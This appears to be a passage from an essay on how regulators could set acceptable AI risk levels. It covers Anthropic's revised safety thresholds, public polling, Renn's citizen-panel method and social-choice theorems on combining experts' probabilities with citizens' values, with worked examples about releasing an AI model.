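Developers can also rewrite limits that they set themselves. Anthropic lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange about the company's latest safety policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the policy drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A limit protects the public much less if the company can move it when it becomes inconvenient, though Amodei may be right that a rigid promise made years earlier would now be a bad one.

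Governments aren't neutral either, since they want tax revenue, military advantage and a lead over rival countries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung nevertheless think regulators are ultimately the most appropriate people to define how much risk is too much. The case for this is fairly strong, because voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf but have no such power over a company.

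### Asking the public for a number

The usual survey questions don't give a regulator a usable measure of how much AI risk the public would accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

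This shows that most of them wanted more caution, but it doesn't provide an acceptance criterion. One respondent may consider a system "proven safe" when the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 100, and another when it is below 1 in a million. The question also mixes facts and values, because someone's answer may depend on whether they think superhuman AI is likely to be dangerous. And the 64% combines people who would accept some risk with people who would accept none.

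A better question would supply the facts and ask only for the value judgment: "Suppose an AI system would save 10,000 lives a year by improving medical care, but might cause an accident that kills 100,000 people. What is the highest yearly chance of that accident you would accept?" A person who cared only about the expected number of deaths would answer just under 10%, since a 10% chance of 100,000 deaths is 10,000 deaths a year on average. Someone who answered 1 in 1,000 would be treating a death in the accident as about 100 times as bad as a death the system prevents.

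The level of risk people say they would accept may depend on the answer format as much as college graduates' estimates of extinction risk did. Organisers could test this by asking half the respondents to answer as a percentage and the other half as "1 in X". If the two halves differed by a factor of a thousand, a regulator would know that neither number was reliable enough to put in a rule.

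## Combining experts' probabilities with the public's values

A successful survey gives its organisers one set of answers about how likely outcomes are and another about how much they matter. The expected-utility formula requires a single probability and a single utility for each outcome. But experts disagree about probabilities and citizens disagree about values, so someone has to decide whether and how to combine their answers.

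### Three jobs for three groups

Ortwin Renn, the sociologist whose thinking influenced the British nuclear waste committee, adapted a German method for this. Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public Participation in Decision Making*, divide the work into three steps:

1. Stakeholders, such as companies, unions and churches, supply the criteria for judging the options.
2. Experts estimate how each option would perform on each criterion. They work in small groups, and those furthest from the median have to defend their estimates in front of everyone. The result is a range of defensible estimates, with reasons.
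3. Randomly chosen citizens, in panels of about 25, evaluate the options. They spend three to five days hearing experts and stakeholders, then weigh the criteria and make a recommendation.

Stakeholders don't set the weights, because a company that wants a power plant would choose whichever weights favoured the plant. Analysts calculate a weighted sum for each citizen, but only to help that citizen think. If the sum and the citizen's overall judgment favour different options, the analysts ask why, and the citizen's judgment stands.

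In 1982 the West German research ministry asked Renn's team to find out which of four national energy plans people would accept. The main dispute was over nuclear power. Stakeholders supplied 141 criteria, and about 30 experts rated the plans. Renn (1986) reports in *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate* that the federation of citizens' environmental groups declined to take part, and that one politician complained that the list of criteria was too much. Twenty-four panels then met for four days each, but only a fifth of the people invited came.

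Every panel rejected the plan with a high energy supply and recommended saving energy instead. The panels disliked nuclear power but thought the country needed it. The ministry particularly wanted to know about nuclear power's future, but Renn's accounts differ on how long the panels thought the country would need it. The 1986 paper has "in the long run", while the 1993 paper refers to an intermediate period.

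The method of combining the answers also affected how antinuclear the result was. *An empirical investigation of citizens' preferences among four energy scenarios*, a 1984 paper from the same project, reports that most citizens favoured the moderate plans. But when the team calculated scores from the citizens' own ratings, the most antinuclear plan came first for more than 40% of them. The paper attributes this difference partly to cognitive factors and the influence of other people.

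Some reviewers of the study thought citizen panels were good for educating the public but didn't want to give the panels' recommendations any authority, because the citizens had no planning experience and wouldn't have to answer for the results. Renn and colleagues agree that panels should only advise.

### One decision, six answers

Suppose a regulator can let a company release a medical AI model now or make it wait a year for more tests. Everyone accepts that releasing it now would save 100 lives that year through better diagnosis. But someone might use the model in an attack that would kill 5,000 people, and the tests would remove that danger. Three experts put the chance of the attack at 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

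Two citizen panels supply the weights. Panel A counts a death in the attack the same as a death from a missed diagnosis. Panel B counts it four times as much, because the victims would have had no say in the risk. If p is the chance of an attack and w is the weight on a death in it, then

score for release = 100 − w × 5,000 × p

Delay scores zero, so release wins if its score is positive.

| | Expert 1: 0.1% | Expert 2: 1% | Expert 3: 5% |
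|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A (w = 1) | Release (+95) | Release (+50) | Delay (−150) |
| Panel B (w = 4) | Release (+80) | Delay (−100) | Delay (−900) |

It would be wrong for the regulator to choose delay just because the six scores favor it by an average of 154. Nearly all of that average comes from one score, the −900 produced by combining the most worried expert's probabilities with the more cautious panel's values. The other five scores average −5. It would be just as wrong to treat the table as a tied vote, three to three, because the experts may not be equally credible and the panels may not represent equal numbers of people.

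The table is more useful left as it is. Panel A favours release if the chance of an attack is below 2%, and Panel B if it is below 0.5%. If Expert 1 or Expert 3 is right, the panels agree on whether to release. If Expert 2 is right, more research on attacks won't resolve their disagreement, and whoever has the authority to set the acceptable risk must decide how much a death in an attack should count.

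### The 1979 theorem

A regulator who wants a single answer might average the experts' probabilities, average the public's values, and put both averages into the formula. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, found a problem with all such schemes. They considered a group that chooses by expected utility and meets four conditions:

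1. The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
2. The group's values depend only on its members' values.
3. If all the members give the same probability, the group adopts it.
4. The group never chooses an option if every member prefers some other available option. (Economists call this the Pareto condition.)

All four sound reasonable. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that a group can guarantee them only if its pooling of beliefs is dictatorial, meaning it always adopts one particular member's probabilities.

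The first two conditions describe any scheme that separates factual questions from value questions and then pools each set of answers. The theorem therefore applies to medians and weighted averages as well as simple averages. It implies that some possible set of answers would make such a scheme reject what everybody wants, but not that every set would.

For example, Ann and Bob have to decide together whether to release an AI model. S is the event that the release helps small companies catch up with large ones. Ann thinks S is likely and would welcome it. Bob thinks S is unlikely and would hate it, because he wants AI to stay with a few large companies that the government can watch. Both assign a value of 0 to not releasing the model.

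| | Chance of S | Value of release if S | Value if not S | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Bob | 10% | −1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Average | 50% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Ann's expected value for releasing the model is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.7. Bob's is the same with the two outcomes swapped, so both want to release it. But if the group averages their beliefs and values separately, the expected value of release is −0.1, and the group rejects it.

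### Agreement for opposite reasons

The main reply is that this agreement deserves little deference. People can disagree about both the probabilities and the values and still prefer the same option when the two disagreements cancel out. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (1997) and argued that a group has no duty to respect it.

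Ann and Bob both favour release only because they disagree about the probability of S. If they agreed on it, Ann would favour release only if that probability was above 55%, and Bob only if it was below 45%, so they would never both favour release. Whether or not S happens, release will leave one of them worse off than doing nothing.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he is at least five-sixths sure of winning. They can't both be right about their chances. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society shouldn't treat the men's agreement as a reason to approve of the duel, but not that society should stop it.

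They therefore replace the Pareto condition with a weaker one that applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone finds two such options equally good, the group must too. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Extra conditions are needed to rule out negative weights. The weaker condition therefore requires averaging probabilities and utilities separately. Ann and Bob disagree about the chance of S, so the group may reject release without violating the condition.

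This seems a good reply to anyone who uses the theorem to object to asking separate questions. The separate answers reveal that Ann and Bob agree for opposite reasons. A survey that asked only "Should we release it?" would have recorded two votes in favour.

### Investors and trustees

Overruling people who agree with each other can still be paternalistic. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) thinks this depends on whether the decision is about their own interests or someone else's.

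In Nehring's example, two people consider an investment that will return ten times their money if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One investor gives the events chances of 90% and 10%, and the other gives 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, just too low to justify investing. But if they average their probabilities for each event, they get 50% for both, which raises the chance of success to 25% and makes the investment look excellent. Both investors want the same thing, so the conflict comes entirely from averaging their beliefs one event at a time. People who ask AI experts about each step towards a catastrophe and then multiply the averages could run into the same problem.

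Nehring thinks there is a strong case for respecting their refusal if the money is their own. They have already heard each other's arguments, and neither believes the 25% figure. Even if one of them is being irrational, people arguably have a right to make their own mistakes.

Now suppose they are trustees investing for a child, a case Nehring calls *shared responsibility*. The trustees' preferences about what to do don't count in themselves, and their opinions matter only as evidence about what will be good for the child. The group may then reasonably base its decision on its opinion about each event and invest, even though each trustee alone would have refused.

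An AI release involves both situations. Experts advising a regulator are like the trustees, so the regulator need not defer to their shared wish to release a model, only to their evidence. Citizens who will live with the consequences are more like the investors. Nehring leaves open what to do when people have both responsibility and self-interest, as an expert who lives in the affected country would.

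### When new evidence arrives

Averaging has another fault, which Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates with a new version of the duel. Call the men Smith and Jones. Smith wins if he is stronger. Jones wins if he is stronger, or if he has a better weapon. Then both men learn that Jones doesn't have a better weapon. Each correctly updates his beliefs, but the group's probability depends on whether it averages before or after the news:

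| | Chance that Smith wins, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's belief | 85% | 94% |
| Jones's belief | 15% | 50% |
| Group averages first, then updates | 50% | 83% |
| Members update first, then group averages | 50% | 72% |
| Dietrich's rule, in either order | 50% | 80.5% |

The average of the values Dietrich gives the men favours a duel if Smith's chance is above 80%. So whether the group chose a duel would depend on the order of its calculations. A ministry could have the same problem if it averaged experts' forecasts in January and updated that average after an AI incident in March, instead of asking the experts again.

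Dietrich's rule averages values in the ordinary way but combines beliefs with a geometric mean. For two people, this means multiplying their probabilities for each possible state of the world, taking the square root, and rescaling the results so they add up to 100%. Dietrich proved that when there are at least three possible states, only rules of this kind update consistently, respond smoothly to changes of opinion, and preserve agreement among people who share all their beliefs. With only two states, as in Ann and Bob's case, other rules can also meet these conditions. Dietrich's rule also gives S a probability of 50%, so it too rejects release.

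Dietrich's rule respects fewer agreements than the rule of Gilboa and colleagues. The investors in Nehring's example agree on a probability of 9% for opposite reasons, and Dietrich, too, thinks such an agreement can be spurious. Averaging the investors' probabilities for the four possible combinations of events keeps the 9%, while Dietrich's rule gives 25%.

With the geometric mean, one expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0% brings the group's figure down to 0%, however high the other estimates are. Dietrich also concedes that ordinary averaging works better when organisers split one possible state into several. It seems safest to calculate both averages and check whether the decision depends on which one is used.

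Letting people give a range of probabilities doesn't remove the basic conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that one version of the Pareto condition can't be combined with respect for everyone's tastes, even if everyone shares the same set of possible probabilities.

### If only the experts' beliefs count

Renn's procedure takes probabilities from the experts and values from the citizens, rather than averaging the two groups' beliefs. If the citizens accept the experts' probabilities, spurious unanimity disappears because everyone is using the same ones. Ann and Bob would no longer both want release, whatever probability the experts gave for S.

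The conflict returns if the citizens don't accept the probability the regulator uses. Suppose the regulator uses Expert 2's estimate of 1%, while everyone on Panel A believes Expert 3's 5%. The regulator then releases the model based on Panel A's values, although everyone on Panel A opposes this. The members share both their beliefs and their values, so their agreement isn't spurious. The regulator can defend overruling them only by arguing that they are wrong about the facts.

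Experts can be overruled in the same way if each of them answers only part of the question. Suppose a regulator will release a model if an engineer finds it safe and a doctor finds it useful. The engineer thinks it is safe but useless, and the doctor thinks it is useful but dangerous. Both oppose release, but the regulator releases it anyway. Nehring shows that giving different factual questions to entirely separate groups of experts always makes such a conflict possible. The usual defence is that the doctor should trust the engineer about safety, in which case she will favour release and the conflict will disappear.

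That defence is often right, but people can have good reasons for not trusting experts. *Public Participation in Hazard Management* (Renn, Webler and Johnson, 1991) describes how New Jersey's environmental department hired Renn's team in 1988 to run citizen panels about a plan to spread sewage sludge on a university's research farm. Nine experts judged that under the state's rules the risks would be negligible, except for lead. The residents appreciated the experts' information and supported this kind of research. But they distrusted the department, and they feared that a small experiment would grow into a large programme that would harm the town's farms and landscape. The experts had expected them to worry about health and smells instead. The residents took over the meetings and rejected the project, and the university withdrew it.

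Renn and colleagues distinguish disputes about facts, about whether an institution is competent, and about how people want to live. They think agencies tend to treat all three as disputes about facts, because agencies are strongest there. Residents then have to present their other worries as claims about pollution, and officials consider them irrational. Renn's team also concluded that panels are badly suited to yes-or-no decisions, because people tend to choose the easy option of refusing. This would be a reason not to give a panel only a choice between release and delay.

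The experts' estimate in New Jersey also depended on the state's rules being in force. A resident could accept all of their chemistry and still expect more pollution than they did, because she doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. The same could happen with the AI model. Suppose Expert 2's 1% assumes that the company keeps its promises about security, and that the chance of an attack is 10% if it doesn't. A citizen who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the company will break its promises should put the overall chance at

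0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

This is above Panel A's limit of 2%, so she would choose delay. She shares Panel A's values and accepts both of the expert's figures, so her disagreement with the regulator is about another factual question, which a survey that asked the public only about values would not reveal. Auditors and former employees might know more than she does about whether a company will keep its word, but computer scientists don't necessarily.

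The organisers could ask Expert 2 for both figures and ask the citizens how likely they think the company is to keep its promises. They could then add the citizens' own 2.8% to the table as a new column. If that column led to the same decision as Expert 2's, the distrust wouldn't matter for this choice. Here it changes Panel A's answer from release to delay, so a regulator who releases the model anyway should explain why the company can be trusted.
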